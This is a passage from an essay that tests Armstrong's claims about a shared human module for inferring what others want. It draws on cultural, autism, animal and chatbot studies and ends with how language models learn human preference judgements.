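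Frank's case is less clear. He may never have thought about months in a coma until a researcher asked him, and he may have worked out his answer on the spot from a general idea of the sort of man he is. In that case, he had no earlier preference for Clare to detect, and her mistake would be little evidence of how well she can read him. But suppose Frank once watched his own father die on a ventilator and decided that he would never accept one. He then has a real preference based on a memory he can consult, and Clare may have no way of learning about it unless he tells her.

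## Observers from different cultures, autistic and non-autistic: how similar the judgements are

Frank, the stroke patient who can't speak, also has a son, Tom. If the doctors ask Tom and Clare separately and both say their father would refuse the ventilator, their answers agree, which is all the observer agreement claim requires, whether or not they are right.

Agreement is easier to test than accuracy because it doesn't require knowing what Frank really wants. Armstrong's formula is supposed to hold for any two people, but Tom and Clare grew up in the same house with the same father. A harder test would compare observers with less in common, such as people from different cultures, or autistic and non-autistic people.

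### How much agreement is a lot

Suppose Tom and Clare watch films of 100 acts and judge whether the person wanted to do each one or did it by mistake. Each of them judges 80 acts as wanted, and their judgements match for 80 of the 100.

| | Clare says "wanted" | Clare says "mistake" |
|---|---|---|
| Tom says "wanted" | 70 | 10 |
| Tom says "mistake" | 10 | 10 |

We would expect much of this agreement by chance. If each of them had picked 80 acts at random to call wanted, they would agree about 68 on average, with 64 wanted (0.8 × 0.8) and 4 mistakes (0.2 × 0.2). Kappa, the measure that also compares relatives' predictions with chance, is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. Their agreement is weakest about mistakes. Of the 30 acts that at least one of them called a mistake, both did so for only 10. Armstrong needs E to tell wants from mistakes, so these 30 acts matter more to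 him than the 70 that both called wanted.

Kappa can also be misleading. If Tom and Clare each called 95 of the 100 acts wanted and gave the same answer for 92, they would disagree less often than before, but kappa would fall to 0.16 because they would be expected to agree on 90.5 by chance.

Even two people with identical modules might not reach a kappa of 1, because the same person might sort some of the films differently on a second viewing. If Clare sorted them again next month and her two attempts agreed with a kappa of only 0.4, her kappa of 0.375 with Tom would be about as high as anyone could expect. If her attempts agreed at 0.9, most of her disagreement with Tom would come from a real difference in how they judge.

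Averages make observers look more alike than they are. If any two people's rankings correlate at r, the average rankings of two groups of n people correlate at:

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r at 0.3 and 40 people in each group, the correlation between the two groups' averages is 0.94. Two groups can therefore agree almost perfectly on average even if their individual members agree rather poorly. Jern and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between inverse planning and the students' rankings of sweets, but they averaged the rankings of about 40 students, so the result is weak evidence of how well individual students agreed with each other.

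### Character and circumstances

Miller's 1984 study, which Armstrong cites as his example of variation, compared Americans in Chicago with Hindus in the southern Indian city of Mysore. She asked adults and children aged 8, 11 and 15 to describe good and bad things that people they knew had done, and to explain why. Miller classed reasons such as "She is generous" as general dispositions, and reasons about somebody's role, relationships or surroundings as context.

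About 40 per cent of the reasons the American adults gave were dispositions and 18 per cent were context. For the Hindu adults, the percentages were almost exactly reversed. A textbook figure, Macmillan's *Cultural difference in making attributions*, leaves out the reasons that fitted neither category and plots dispositions as a share of the rest, which gives roughly 69 per cent for the American adults and 31 per cent for the Hindu adults. The gap was larger among adults than among children, which suggests that people learn these habits of explanation as they grow up.

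The difference between the cultures is large, but people within each culture still disagree a lot. If two adults each gave one reason for the same act, at these rates and regardless of what the act was, an American and a Hindu would give the same kind of reason 43 per cent of the time, and two Americans would do so only 57 per cent of the time. Both figures are probably too low, because real observers respond to the details of the act.

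It is also unclear how far Miller's participants disagreed about what anyone wanted. One Hindu participant described a motorcycle accident. The rider, a lawyer, took his injured passenger to hospital and then left for court without finding out how badly hurt the man was, and the passenger died. An American who heard the story explained the lawyer's behaviour as irresponsibility. A Hindu explained that he had a duty to his client and might not have realised that the injury was serious. Both could accept that the lawyer wanted to get to court, but the American would expect him to abandon an injured friend even on a free afternoon, and the Hindu wouldn't. So the difference in explanation may affect predictions about new situations more than judgements of what somebody wanted in this one.

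The accident also shows why researchers need to give both groups the same acts to explain, since Americans and Indians may know people who do different things. Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng did this with American and Chinese students in *Culture and cause* (1994). The students differed in how they explained social events, such as the movements of cartoon fish around a group, but not physical ones. English-language newspapers also attributed certain crimes more to the criminal's character, while Chinese-language newspapers attributed the same crimes more to his situation.

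In 1998, Incheol Choi and Richard Nisbett asked Koreans and Americans to judge a writer's real opinion from an essay, although an experimenter had told the writer which side to argue. Both groups tended to conclude that the writer believed what the essay said. When participants had first been told which side to argue in an essay of their own, the Koreans drew this conclusion much less, and the Americans hardly changed. *Culture and Causal Cognition*, a review by Ara Norenzayan and Nisbett, accordingly describes East Asians as explaining behaviour by the interaction of character and context, and not by context alone. This fits the hypothesis better than a simple contrast between cultures would, because observers in both places start with much the same guess about what somebody thinks and differ in how readily they correct it.

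### Intentions in small-scale societies

Psychologists' understanding of how people interpret minds is based mainly on Europeans and Americans, as the psychologist Angeline Lillard pointed out in the 1990s. Comparing Chicago with Mysore also covers only cities with courts and lawyers. The anthropologist Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) therefore presented stories about wrongdoing to 322 people in ten societies, eight of them small-scale, including the Hadza of Tanzania and the people of Yasawa Island in Fiji. In one story, a man takes somebody's bag at a market. Some participants were told that he meant to steal it, and others that he mistook it for his own.

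People in Los Angeles judged the deliberate theft far more harshly than the mistake, but on Yasawa the man's intention made little difference. The effect of intention varied widely between the societies studied, and in some cases it was not detectable.

The story made the man's intention clear, so participants only had to decide how much it mattered. Their answers therefore don't show that people on Yasawa fail to distinguish the thief from the man who made a mistake, a failure that would count heavily against the hypothesis. A shopkeeper who charges for every broken vase may still know which customers dropped one by accident. People everywhere also excused some acts because of the reasons behind them, such as self-defence, so they evidently took some account of motives.

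Yasawa is one of many Pacific societies where people say that nobody can know what is in another person's mind. Anthropologists call this the opacity doctrine. The Urapmin of Papua New Guinea told Joel Robbins that one can't see into another's heart. The doctrine also affects behaviour. Elinor Ochs observed that when a Samoan child says something unclear, adults tend to ask the child to repeat it, whereas middle-class American parents would guess what the child meant and check the guess.

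People can decline to say what others want and still be able to work it out, so we needn't take these statements literally and conclude that E is missing from much of the Pacific. A British guest who notices that his hosts want him to leave doesn't usually say so either. Some anthropologists think the doctrine is really about manners and authority, since telling people what you think is in their hearts claims a right to speak for them.

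Rita McNamara and colleagues (2019) asked people on Yasawa to judge accidents, in which someone causes harm without meaning to, and failed attempts, in which someone means harm but causes none. The islanders judged accidents more harshly than North Americans did, while North Americans put more weight on intent. In a second study, the researchers first prompted some of the islanders to think about thoughts instead of actions, and those islanders judged failed attempts more harshly. A short prompt can't have given them a new ability, so they must already have been able to consider intentions but ordinarily gave them less weight.

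These studies provide more evidence about when people use their estimates of what others want than about whether those estimates agree. To test agreement, researchers would have to show people in each society the man at the market without explaining his intention, then ask whether he meant to steal the bag.

### Disagreement about what is rational

Two people from the same culture can watch the same choice, agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether it was a mistake. The economist Maurice Allais devised a famous case in the 1950s. Sam first chooses between these:

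- £1 million for certain
- a 10 per cent chance of £5 million, an 89 per cent chance of £1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing

He takes the certain million. He then chooses a 10 per cent chance of £5 million over an 11 per cent chance of £1 million. Many people make the same two choices.

Let U(1) and U(5) be how much Sam values £1 million and £5 million, and let nothing have a value of 0. If he picks whatever has the highest expected value to him, his first choice implies:

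U(1) > 0.10 × U(5) + 0.89 × U(1)

Subtracting 0.89 × U(1) from both sides leaves 0.11 × U(1) > 0.10 × U(5). But his second choice implies that 0.10 × U(5) > 0.11 × U(1), so no values for the money can make both choices correct.

One observer will conclude that Sam made a mistake, while another will say that he also wants to avoid regret. If he gambled in the first case and got nothing, he would hate knowing that he could have had a million for certain. In the second case, he would probably have got nothing anyway. On this account, both choices serve his preferences.

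In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied how people judge such cases. Roughly, the axiom requires Sam to ignore any outcome that is the same whichever option he picks, such as the 89 per cent chance of a million. Participants disagreed about which pair of choices was rational. The researchers then gave them arguments, and Armstrong and Mindermann report that some participants changed their minds about what was rational, though many others still rejected the axiom.

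This disagreement counts against the strong form of the observer agreement claim, because it concerns the very thing E is for. Clare might also judge Sam differently after reading an argument, so even her agreement with herself has limits. But Allais designed his problem to be difficult. In an easier case, such as Sam turning down £5 million because he misread it as £5, everybody would call the choice a mistake.

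Observers can also disagree about everyday cases. Gill and Andreychik (2014) suggest in *The Social Explanatory Styles Questionnaire* that people develop general theories of why things happen to others and apply them to questions such as why somebody is poor. A man who thinks that people generally get what they work for may conclude that his unemployed neighbour doesn't want a job. His wife may think that luck matters more and conclude that the neighbour wants a job but can't find one.

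### Misunderstanding that runs both ways

Autistic and non-autistic people often share a culture and even a family, so differences between them are hard to attribute to upbringing. Many psychologists have explained autistic people's social difficulties by a weakness in theory of mind. In Armstrong's terms, autistic people would have a faulty empathy module (E), and everyone else would have a good one.

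In 2012, Damian Milton, a sociologist who is himself autistic, proposed that non-autistic people have trouble reading autistic people, just as autistic people have trouble reading them. He called this the double empathy problem. Because non-autistic people are the majority, people blame the autistic person when a conversation goes wrong. According to a later statement quoted in *The social self*, the breakdown can happen between any two people and becomes more likely the more their dispositions differ.

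If Milton is right, E might work best on people who resemble the person using it. Autistic and non-autistic people would then each read members of their own group well and members of the other group badly. This prediction is fairly definite, although critics have complained that the proposal is too vague to test.

For *How easy is it to read the minds of people with autism*, Sheppard, Pillai and colleagues (2016) filmed autistic and non-autistic people reacting to one of four events, such as hearing a joke or receiving compliments. Non-autistic viewers then watched the clips without sound and guessed which event had happened. They guessed more accurately when the person in the clip was non-autistic. Other viewers rated the autistic people as equally expressive for three of the four events, so showing less doesn't fully explain the difference. The autistic people reacted differently, and the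 viewers didn't know how to interpret their reactions.

In *Do you feel me?*, Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues (2024) found a smaller difference with longer clips. Eighty-one people from the general population watched narrators describe emotional events and continuously rated how strongly the narrators felt while speaking. For happy stories, their ratings correlated with the narrators' own at 0.87 when the narrator was non-autistic and 0.78 when the narrator was autistic. The gap was smaller for sadness, and there was no clear gap for anger or fear. However, the clips featured only two autistic and two non-autistic narrators, so one unusually hard-to-read narrator could have produced much of the result.

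Neither study shows whether autistic viewers would have done better, but an experiment by Rosanna Edey and colleagues (2016) does. They asked autistic and non-autistic adults to move two triangles to show, for example, one mocking or surprising the other, and then to interpret animations by both groups. Only the non-autistic people showed the expected advantage with animations by their own group. Autistic people did about equally well with both groups' animations.

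Schuster, Okamoto and colleagues repeated the test with 49 people in Britain and 48 in Japan (*A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults*, 2025). After each animation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how well each of six words described it. Their score was the rating for the correct word minus the average rating for the other five, so random ratings would average a score of 0.

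For words about mental states, British non-autistic observers scored about 7 points lower on animations by autistic people than on those by non-autistic people, though the estimate was uncertain (95 per cent interval from 15.6 points lower to 1.4 points higher). The gap became clearer when the analysis also included words like "following" and "searching". The result therefore supports Milton's argument less strongly, because observers seem to have had trouble with the movements themselves and not specifically with the thoughts behind them. British autistic observers again had no advantage with animations by autistic people.

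In Japan, the gap for non-autistic observers was close to zero, but the interval ran from about −9 to +9 points, so a gap as large as the British one is still possible. Japanese participants also scored higher than British ones overall. Schuster and colleagues suspect that the task doesn't measure quite the same thing in both countries, and they do not conclude that the Japanese participants are better at reading minds.

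If people interpret a movement by asking what they would mean by it, as the reuse claim holds, they should be more accurate about movements like their own. Autistic people tend to move more jerkily, and in the triangle task British observers were slightly more accurate about animations whose jerkiness was closer to that of the animations they made themselves. The Japanese observers didn't show this pattern. They may rely less on movement to express what they feel, in which case their own movements wouldn't help them much in judging what anyone else feels.

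As in the Pacific, what people say about their mindreading can differ from how well they do it. In *Mindreading beliefs in same- and cross-neurotype interactions*, autistic people rated their ability to read non-autistic minds much lower than non-autistic people did, but rated their ability to read autistic minds at least as high. In the triangle studies, however, they showed no such advantage with their own group.

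Alkhaldi, Sheppard and Mitchell (2019), in *Is There a Link Between Autistic People Being Perceived Unfavorably*, found that viewers gave less favourable ratings to people whose reactions were harder to interpret, with correlations of about 0.6, whether or not those people were autistic. Viewers may dislike people they find hard to read, though the researchers accept that there are other explanations.

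### Stories passed along a chain

*Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (Crompton, Ropar and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment that did most to popularise double empathy. The researchers arranged 72 people into nine chains of eight. Three chains were autistic, three were non-autistic, and three alternated between autistic and non-autistic people. A researcher read the first person in each chain a story about a bear's surreal adventure, which contained 30 details. That person told it to the second, who told it to the third, and so on.

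| | Autistic chains | Non-autistic chains | Mixed chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average details passed on, out of 30 | 13.0 | 12.4 | 8.9 |
| Average share of what the first person passed on | 64% | 59% | 52% |

The autistic chains did as well as the non-autistic ones, and the mixed chains did worse. This is weaker evidence than it seems that communication fails mainly between the groups, because the mixed chains were already behind at the first person, who heard the story from the researcher in every chain. According to the study's regression, the mixed chains started about 5.5 details lower than the non-autistic ones and lost 1.6 details per person, compared with 2.2 in the non-autistic chains. These figures imply that the mixed chains declined more slowly, although the paper describes their decline as faster.

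The first person in every mixed chain was non-autistic and knew that the next was autistic. Crompton and colleagues suggest that these first people may have been anxious, or may have simplified the story for their listener's sake. That would be a kind of failure of understanding. But there were only three mixed chains, so the first person in each may also just have happened to have a poor memory, which would have left everyone after them with less to pass on.

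Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025) did not find the effect in a much larger study, *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*. They tested 311 people in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, in chains of six, and each chain passed on a fictional story and a factual passage. A journal had accepted their plan before they collected any data, so they couldn't adjust their predictions to suit the results.

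The mixed chains did no worse than the others on either the story or the factual passage. Crompton and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well two models predict the data. The model that left out the type of chain predicted the data about 8 times better for the story and 125 times better for the factual passage. This is evidence that the type of chain made little difference, not just a failure to detect a difference. Telling people whether the others in their chain were autistic also made little difference to how much they passed on.

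Autistic chains lost about three more details of the fictional story between the first person and the sixth than non-autistic chains did, which nobody had predicted. The evidence was weak (p = 0.042), and the difference did not appear for the factual passage. If the difference is real, it supports the older view that autistic people have some difficulty of their own, at least with stories.

The researchers offer several possible reasons why the original result did not recur. The new participants varied more in age, gender and ethnicity, and these differences may have mattered more than autism did. They were also younger, and younger autistic people may work harder at hiding their autism, which could make mixed conversations go better. These explanations are untested, and the new study had about six times as many chains as the old one, so for now the most likely explanation is that the original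 effect was much smaller than it looked, or wasn't there.

Wilks, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment*, found the same with a task that needed less talking. People showed each other how to twist a puzzle of 24 wedges into the shape of a dog, and the mixed chains again did as well as the others. This isn't an independent confirmation, because the two papers evidently tested almost the same people. Both report the same three sites and the same number of autistic participants, with the same average age.

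The chains are weaker evidence about E than their fame suggests. Someone can repeat a story about a bear, or copy a puzzle, without estimating what the other person wants, and the original researchers deliberately kept social content out of the story. The 2025 result therefore doesn't contradict Sheppard and colleagues, who tested whether people could interpret somebody's reactions, but it does remove the most widely cited evidence that autistic and non-autistic people communicate well within their own groups and badly across them.

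### The modest claim and the strong one

The evidence easily supports Armstrong's modest claim that humans agree far more than random agents would. In 2005, Clark Barrett and colleagues showed Germans and Shuar villagers in the Ecuadorian Amazon moving dots that other people had controlled with an aim such as chasing, courting or fighting, and asked them to identify the aim. Both groups picked the right aim far more often than chance would predict. Such accuracy implies agreement, because two observers who are each right about 80 acts out of 100 must agree about at least 60 of them. In the triangle study, autistic and non-autistic people in both countries also scored well above zero, even on animations made by the other group.

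Agreement between observers gives little support to the idea of a shared module, since similar experience could produce as much agreement. For example, two strangers who have each spent a week watching pigeons will also agree about what pigeons want, but we wouldn't infer that they share a module for understanding pigeons.

None of the evidence here shows agreement close enough to support the stronger claim that people's modules are nearly identical, which Armstrong's remark about lazy evolution suggests. If that claim were true, a German and a Shuar villager should agree with each other about as closely as each agrees with their own judgements on another day. But observers differ in how much they attribute to character, whether they call Sam's choices a mistake and, at least in Britain, whose movements they find easy to read.

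These differences don't refute the strong claim either, because identical modules produce different judgements when they receive different information. The Hindu who excused the lawyer may have known more than the American about what a lawyer in Mysore owes his client. If the American learned this and then gave the same explanation, their modules could still be the same. If they still disagreed after sharing everything they knew about the case, they would have to differ in how they judge.

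Armstrong does not need the strong claim for ordinary purposes. He advises the programmer of the clickbait detector to consider whether people's judgements on the subject diverge widely.

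## Animals and machines: what happens outside typical human circumstances

Armstrong expects the empathy module, E, and the prediction module, P, to fail on beings and situations too different from the ordinary human case. Nobody can yet apply them to merged human-AIs, one of his examples, but people already attribute desires to storms, dogs and chatbots.

The last term of his formula, E_K(ȟ_K), is hard to apply in these cases because it is K's own estimate of what K wants. A storm makes no such estimate, and a dog can't tell anyone about its own. Two observers may still agree on what the storm or the dog wants, but they can't check their answer by asking it.

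### Bullying triangles

In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 students to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometric terms. The others described the shapes as living things, usually people. When Heider and Simmel asked a second group what kind of person the large triangle was, nearly everyone described it as aggressive or a bully.

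These students agreed closely about the character of a shape that wanted nothing, so observers can agree about wants that don't exist. The students probably didn't believe that the triangle was angry, just as people watching a cartoon don't believe that the mouse is real. But the film shows how readily people interpret movement in terms of motives.

Armstrong pairs this error with its opposite, failing to see other people's motives. He thinks both depend on the strength of E. If we could weaken a person's E, she would stop attributing motives to the weather, but she would also make more mistakes about people.

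The patient S.M. offers a rough test of this. A rare disease had destroyed her amygdala, a brain region important for emotion. Heberlein and Adolphs reported in 2004 that she described Heider and Simmel's film in terms of shapes and movements, although her eyesight and her knowledge of social life were intact. She also has trouble recognising fear in faces. That combination fits Armstrong's trade-off, but she is only one patient, and she could still reason about motives. She seems to have lost only the habit of applying that reasoning to moving shapes.

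### Missing the motives of people

The commenter steve2152 disagreed with Armstrong about what dehumanisation removes, arguing that a prison guard who dehumanises prisoners no longer feels bad when they suffer but can still tell when one is trying to escape. The commenter also thought that using the empathy module E is partly a choice, since a torturer soon learns to stop using it on his victim because it is painful, while a child keeps using it on a teddy bear because it is enjoyable.

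Armstrong replied that he was concerned with errors of interpretation, which go beyond a loss of feeling. People tend to see a hostile group as acting in concert, without internal disagreements, and often as openly evil. The guard may be right that a prisoner wants to escape but wrongly assume that the man's motive is to hurt people rather than to see his daughter.

Waytz, Young and Ginges found errors like this in 2014. Democrats and Republicans, and Israelis and Palestinians, tended to think that love for their own group motivated their side of a conflict, while hatred motivated the other side. As Armstrong says, hostility can distort what people believe about others' motives. But offering the Americans money for accurate answers reduced the bias, so the commenter seems right that the ability itself survives.

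### The dog, the lead and the vacuum cleaner

Dogs are a better test of E than triangles, because a dog plausibly has feelings and wants. In 2025, Holly Molinaro and Clive Wynne of Arizona State University published two experiments on how people judge a dog's mood. They filmed a dog in situations they expected it to enjoy, such as seeing its lead or a treat, and others they expected it to dislike, such as a gentle telling-off or the arrival of a vacuum cleaner.

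In the first experiment, 383 people watched clips of a dog and rated how happy and how excited it was. Some clips showed the whole scene, and others showed only the dog. According to Faunalytics' *People Judge Dog Emotions By Situations, Not Signals*, viewers could generally tell the good situations from the bad ones when they saw the whole scene, but their average ratings did not distinguish between the two when they saw only the dog.

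In their second experiment, Molinaro and Wynne showed 485 people clips of a dog, edited so that it seemed to be reacting to something other than what it had actually reacted to. Arizona State University's *Think you understand your dog?* (2025) describes two clips in which the dog makes exactly the same movements. Viewers who saw a vacuum cleaner in the scene said the dog was agitated, while those who saw a lead said it was happy and calm.

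Most participants believed they were judging the dog's behaviour. BBC Science Focus' *Think you understand your dog?* reports that participants chose the situation least often when researchers asked what cues they had used. The shoppers who picked the stockings on the right were similarly unaware that position had influenced them.

It might still be sensible to rely on the situation. Suppose dogs are happy 95 per cent of the time when they see a lead and 10 per cent of the time when they see a vacuum cleaner. A viewer sees a lowered tail, which she thinks is twice as likely in an unhappy dog as in a happy one. By Bayes' rule, she should be about 90 per cent sure that the dog with the lead is happy, but only about 5 per cent sure that the dog with the vacuum cleaner is. She has used the tail correctly in both cases, but it makes little difference because she already had a strong expectation.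 Her method would usually work, but it fails here because the researchers edited the clips to separate the dog's behaviour from its cause.

The poor results in the first experiment are harder to explain away, since viewers who saw only the dog had no other information to use. But nobody measured what the dog was feeling. It may have behaved in much the same way in both kinds of situation, leaving little for even a perfect observer to notice.

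People also use the situation to judge each other. In an example from Faunalytics, people interpret the same facial expression as disgust beside a dirty nappy and as sadness in a graveyard. Relying on the situation is therefore not a failure specific to judging nonhumans. To support the claim that E is limited to typical circumstances, researchers would have to show that people read dogs less accurately than they read other people under the same conditions.

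The experiments fit another part of the hypothesis less well. E is supposed to work from behaviour, but these viewers seem to have judged the dog mostly by asking how a creature would feel in that situation, and they would have given much the same answer if it had behaved differently. They may partly have been asking how they themselves would feel, since people who were in a better mood before the study rated the dog as happier.

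It is unclear whether experience with dogs helps people read their emotions. Participants with more experience of dogs were less likely to identify negative moods. Molinaro also told BBC Science Focus that her father misjudged the dog in the edited clips, although he had acted in them himself. In an earlier project, *The Role of Experience in the Human Perception of Emotion in Dogs*, Wan (2011) had eight behaviour experts rate the emotions in 30 short videos of dogs, then compared the interpretations of people with different amounts of experience. In a 2012 article from this work by Wan and two colleagues, by contrast, people with more experience were better at identifying fearful dogs, while experience made little difference for happy ones. Accuracy was measured by agreement with the experts, who also had to infer what the dogs felt.

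### Predicting a chatbot

Dogs are a fairly mild test because they have lived with people for thousands of years. A language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, is stranger in some ways. It talks like a person but works very differently, and researchers can easily check what it will do.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form expectations of language models. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different one, and could then revise their estimate. Across the 18,972 judgements collected, people revised their estimates in fairly predictable ways. For example, if a model got a chemistry question wrong, they were likely to change their minds about whether it could answer one about metabolism.

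Expecting someone who answers one question correctly to answer an easier or similar one would be reasonable with a person, but it often misled people about the model Llama-2. The model could calculate a quantity in economics and then fail at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of which positions footballers were playing in one question but failed on another with almost the same wording.

Vafa and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate people's expectations and compared these with the answers of eight language models. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4 matched expectations best, at 0.57, when the researchers gave equal weight to right and wrong answers. It came last when they penalised misplaced trust so heavily that a user should rely on a model only if 99 per cent sure of it. The gap was small, at 0.379 against 0.392 for the best model, but it suggests that a more capable model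 can be harder to predict when misplaced trust does the most harm.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence against this. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two experiments in which people, judging difficulty by human standards, thought an AI less accurate if it failed on an easy task than if it failed on a hard one.

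These studies are about what a model can do, whereas E is supposed to estimate what somebody wants. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, came closer by studying choices that depend on taste. They asked 300 Americans to make nine decisions about money, such as how much of 100 tokens to give to a stranger, and then to predict what GPT-4o had chosen, on average, when told to decide on behalf of a human user. Participants earned a bonus for each prediction within 10 per cent of the right answer.

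| Decision | People's average choice | Average prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, if the stranger gets double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine decisions, participants' average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individual participants also leaned towards their own choices. He and colleagues describe both tendencies with one formula:

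prediction = average + ρ × (own choice − average) + r × (GPT-4o's choice − average)

The average is of people's own choices. The number r measures how far participants allowed for GPT-4o being different from people, where 1 means they allowed for it fully, and it was between 0.08 and 0.20. The number ρ measures how far they projected their own choice onto GPT-4o, and it was between 0.15 and 0.49.

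For giving tokens to a stranger, r was about 0.20 and ρ about 0.35. With these values, the formula implies that someone who gives nothing will predict that GPT-4o gives 22 tokens, while someone who gives 50 will predict 40. GPT-4o actually gave 49.

To check whether participants were just repeating their own answers from memory, the researchers also asked them to predict how many of 200 tokens GPT-4o would give away, a decision they had not made themselves. People who had been more generous in the other giving decisions expected GPT-4o to give more. The amounts they had bet were much more weakly related to this prediction, so participants seem to have projected their generosity in particular.

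In a later experiment, another 300 people made the same decisions and predicted what other participants would choose. They projected their own choices about as strongly as the first group had, but their predictions were much more accurate. For example, they expected other people to give away 24 tokens out of 100, and the true average was 20.

This is the best evidence for Armstrong's limit, because it compares human and non-human targets on nearly the same task. People used much the same method for both, and it worked considerably worse for the machine. The two groups took part eight months apart and differed somewhat in age, so the comparison isn't perfect. The size of the gap also depends on GPT-4o, which newer models have replaced. He and colleagues expect the finding that people project their own tastes to last longer, since it doesn't depend on what the AI chooses.

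But people could make these errors without a specialised module. Someone guessing the price of a house in an unfamiliar city will probably start from prices in her own. He et al. suggest that participants may likewise have used a simple default because GPT-4o was hard to predict, but participants with more experience of AI did no better.

### Unusual situations

Armstrong's limit also covers ordinary people in unusual situations, and here de Font-Reaulx is more optimistic. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably wants, such as staying healthy, rather than from how the cousin behaves around scorpions. In the same way, people can predict that others would want to avoid a catastrophe that has never happened.

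In De Font-Reaulx's formula for such inferences, an outcome's value to a person is its value in itself plus the difference it makes to other things the person values. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −10 and believes a vaccine would cut her risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. If she doesn't care about the vaccine for its own sake, it is worth −10 × 0.05 − (−10 × 0.20), or 1.5, to her. An observer who knows she hates having flu can therefore predict that she wants the vaccine before she shows any interest in it.

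De Font-Reaulx offers no experiment, but the argument seems right for cases where the person's more basic wants stay the same and only the situation changes. Armstrong is most worried about cases where the basic wants could change too. If the cousin could alter his mind so that he enjoyed the company of scorpions, we could not tell from his wish to stay healthy whether he would want to make that change.

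### Machines that read people

Armstrong thinks that if people met aliens, each side would misjudge the other's motives, however much information they had. In 2019, he similarly argued that an AI needs a human theory of mind to infer what people want from what they do. People have one by instinct but can't easily spell it out, so he expected that someone would have to implant it in an AI deliberately, and that this would be very hard.

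A reader pointed out that the same argument applies to recognising pictures of cats, which people also do instinctively and can't easily explain. Yet the methods that work best for cats also work for many other things, and systems designed specially for cats tend to do worse. Armstrong was willing to believe that such methods might also work for theory of mind, if researchers trained them on the right data. He added that this wouldn't help where people's preferences are undefined.

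Language models have since done rather well on tests of reasoning about beliefs. In a study published in 2024, the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave them 40 false-belief tasks. To pass a task, a model had to answer correctly in all eight versions of a story. GPT-4 passed 75 per cent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children, while older models passed few or none.

Passing such a test doesn't always mean that a model can use what it has inferred. In one story from *SimpleToM* (Gu and colleagues, 2024), Mary takes a can of crisps to the till, and the crisps inside are mouldy. Across the stories, GPT-4o correctly said whether the person knew about the problem about 96 per cent of the time. But it correctly predicted what the person would do next only about half the time, often answering as if the person knew about the problem. A newer model that reasoned at length before answering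 did much better. In Armstrong's terms, GPT-4o estimated the person's state of mind but often failed to pass the estimate to P.

Results on inferring preferences are closer to what Armstrong had in mind. In a 2025 study by Qiu and colleagues, language models had to recommend the flight a simulated traveller would like best, based on the traveller's earlier choices between flights that differed in price, length and other features. A program that used Bayes' rule kept improving over five rounds, but most of the language models hardly improved after the first. The researchers then trained some of the models to imitate the Bayesian program. These models became much better at recommending flights, and also hotels, which were not part of their training. The researchers did have to implant the skill deliberately, as Armstrong predicted, but it wasn't very hard.

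Models can also predict choices without any clear estimate of what the person wants. Binz and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' models did in almost every experiment. Critics reported that it still did well on some tasks without the instructions that explained them. It may therefore have relied partly on regularities in the choices, such as a tendency to repeat the previous one, which would make it a good prediction module with little or no empathy module.

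Predicting how one individual differs from others is harder for a model. Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) gave a language model people's detailed survey answers and asked it to answer new questions as each person would. Across 164 measures, the correlation between the people's answers and the model's averaged only about 0.2. Like the stranger guessing what Frank wants, a model can often predict well from general information about people.

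Vafa and colleagues tested whether models could predict when a person would revise their expectations of an AI. They scored each model by how often it ranked a case where people changed their minds above one where they didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. GPT-4 reached 0.64 after seeing ten examples. BERT, a much smaller and older model, reached 0.81, but after training on more than 18,000 examples.

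These tests may also not measure theory of mind, because many of the classic stories are in the text that the models learn from. In 2023, the psychologist Tomer Ullman made small changes to some of these stories, such as putting the hidden object in a transparent bag, and found that a model from that time often gave the answer to the original story. Hu, Sosa and Ullman argued in 2025 that researchers disagree partly because some want a model to give the answers people give, while others want it to reach them the way people do. Armstrong's argument only needs a model to give the same answers as people, provided the answers remain good in new situations. More capable models have since replaced the ones tested, so these scores are better evidence of what is possible than of the limit.

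### Why this is compatible with the theorem

The theorem that behaviour alone doesn't determine preferences applies to an observer who has only behaviour to go on, whereas language models also learn from people's descriptions of motives. A novel that says a man slammed the door because he was furious describes the act and gives the author's judgement of the motive. Text contains an enormous number of these judgements, which include people's normative assumptions, just as examples labelled with what a person wants do. Companies add more by paying people to rate the models' answers. The theorem would still apply to a machine that had only silent film of people slamming doors.

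Armstrong seems to have been right that a machine needs something from people before it can infer what they want, but he overestimated how hard it would be to supply. GPT-4 acquired much of what it needed by learning to predict text, without anyone having to write out a theory of mind for it.

A machine that learns people's judgements will also learn their mistakes. If owners' captions describe any dog with a lead as happy, a model trained on those captions will probably do the same. The text such a machine learns from is also mostly about typical circumstances. It includes speculation about people who can rewrite their own desires, but no accounts from experience.

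### Copying people's assumptions

Before these results, Armstrong had suggested a related shortcut. Researchers could extract the normative assumptions that people already make about each other and give them to a machine, instead of working out the right ones from first principles.

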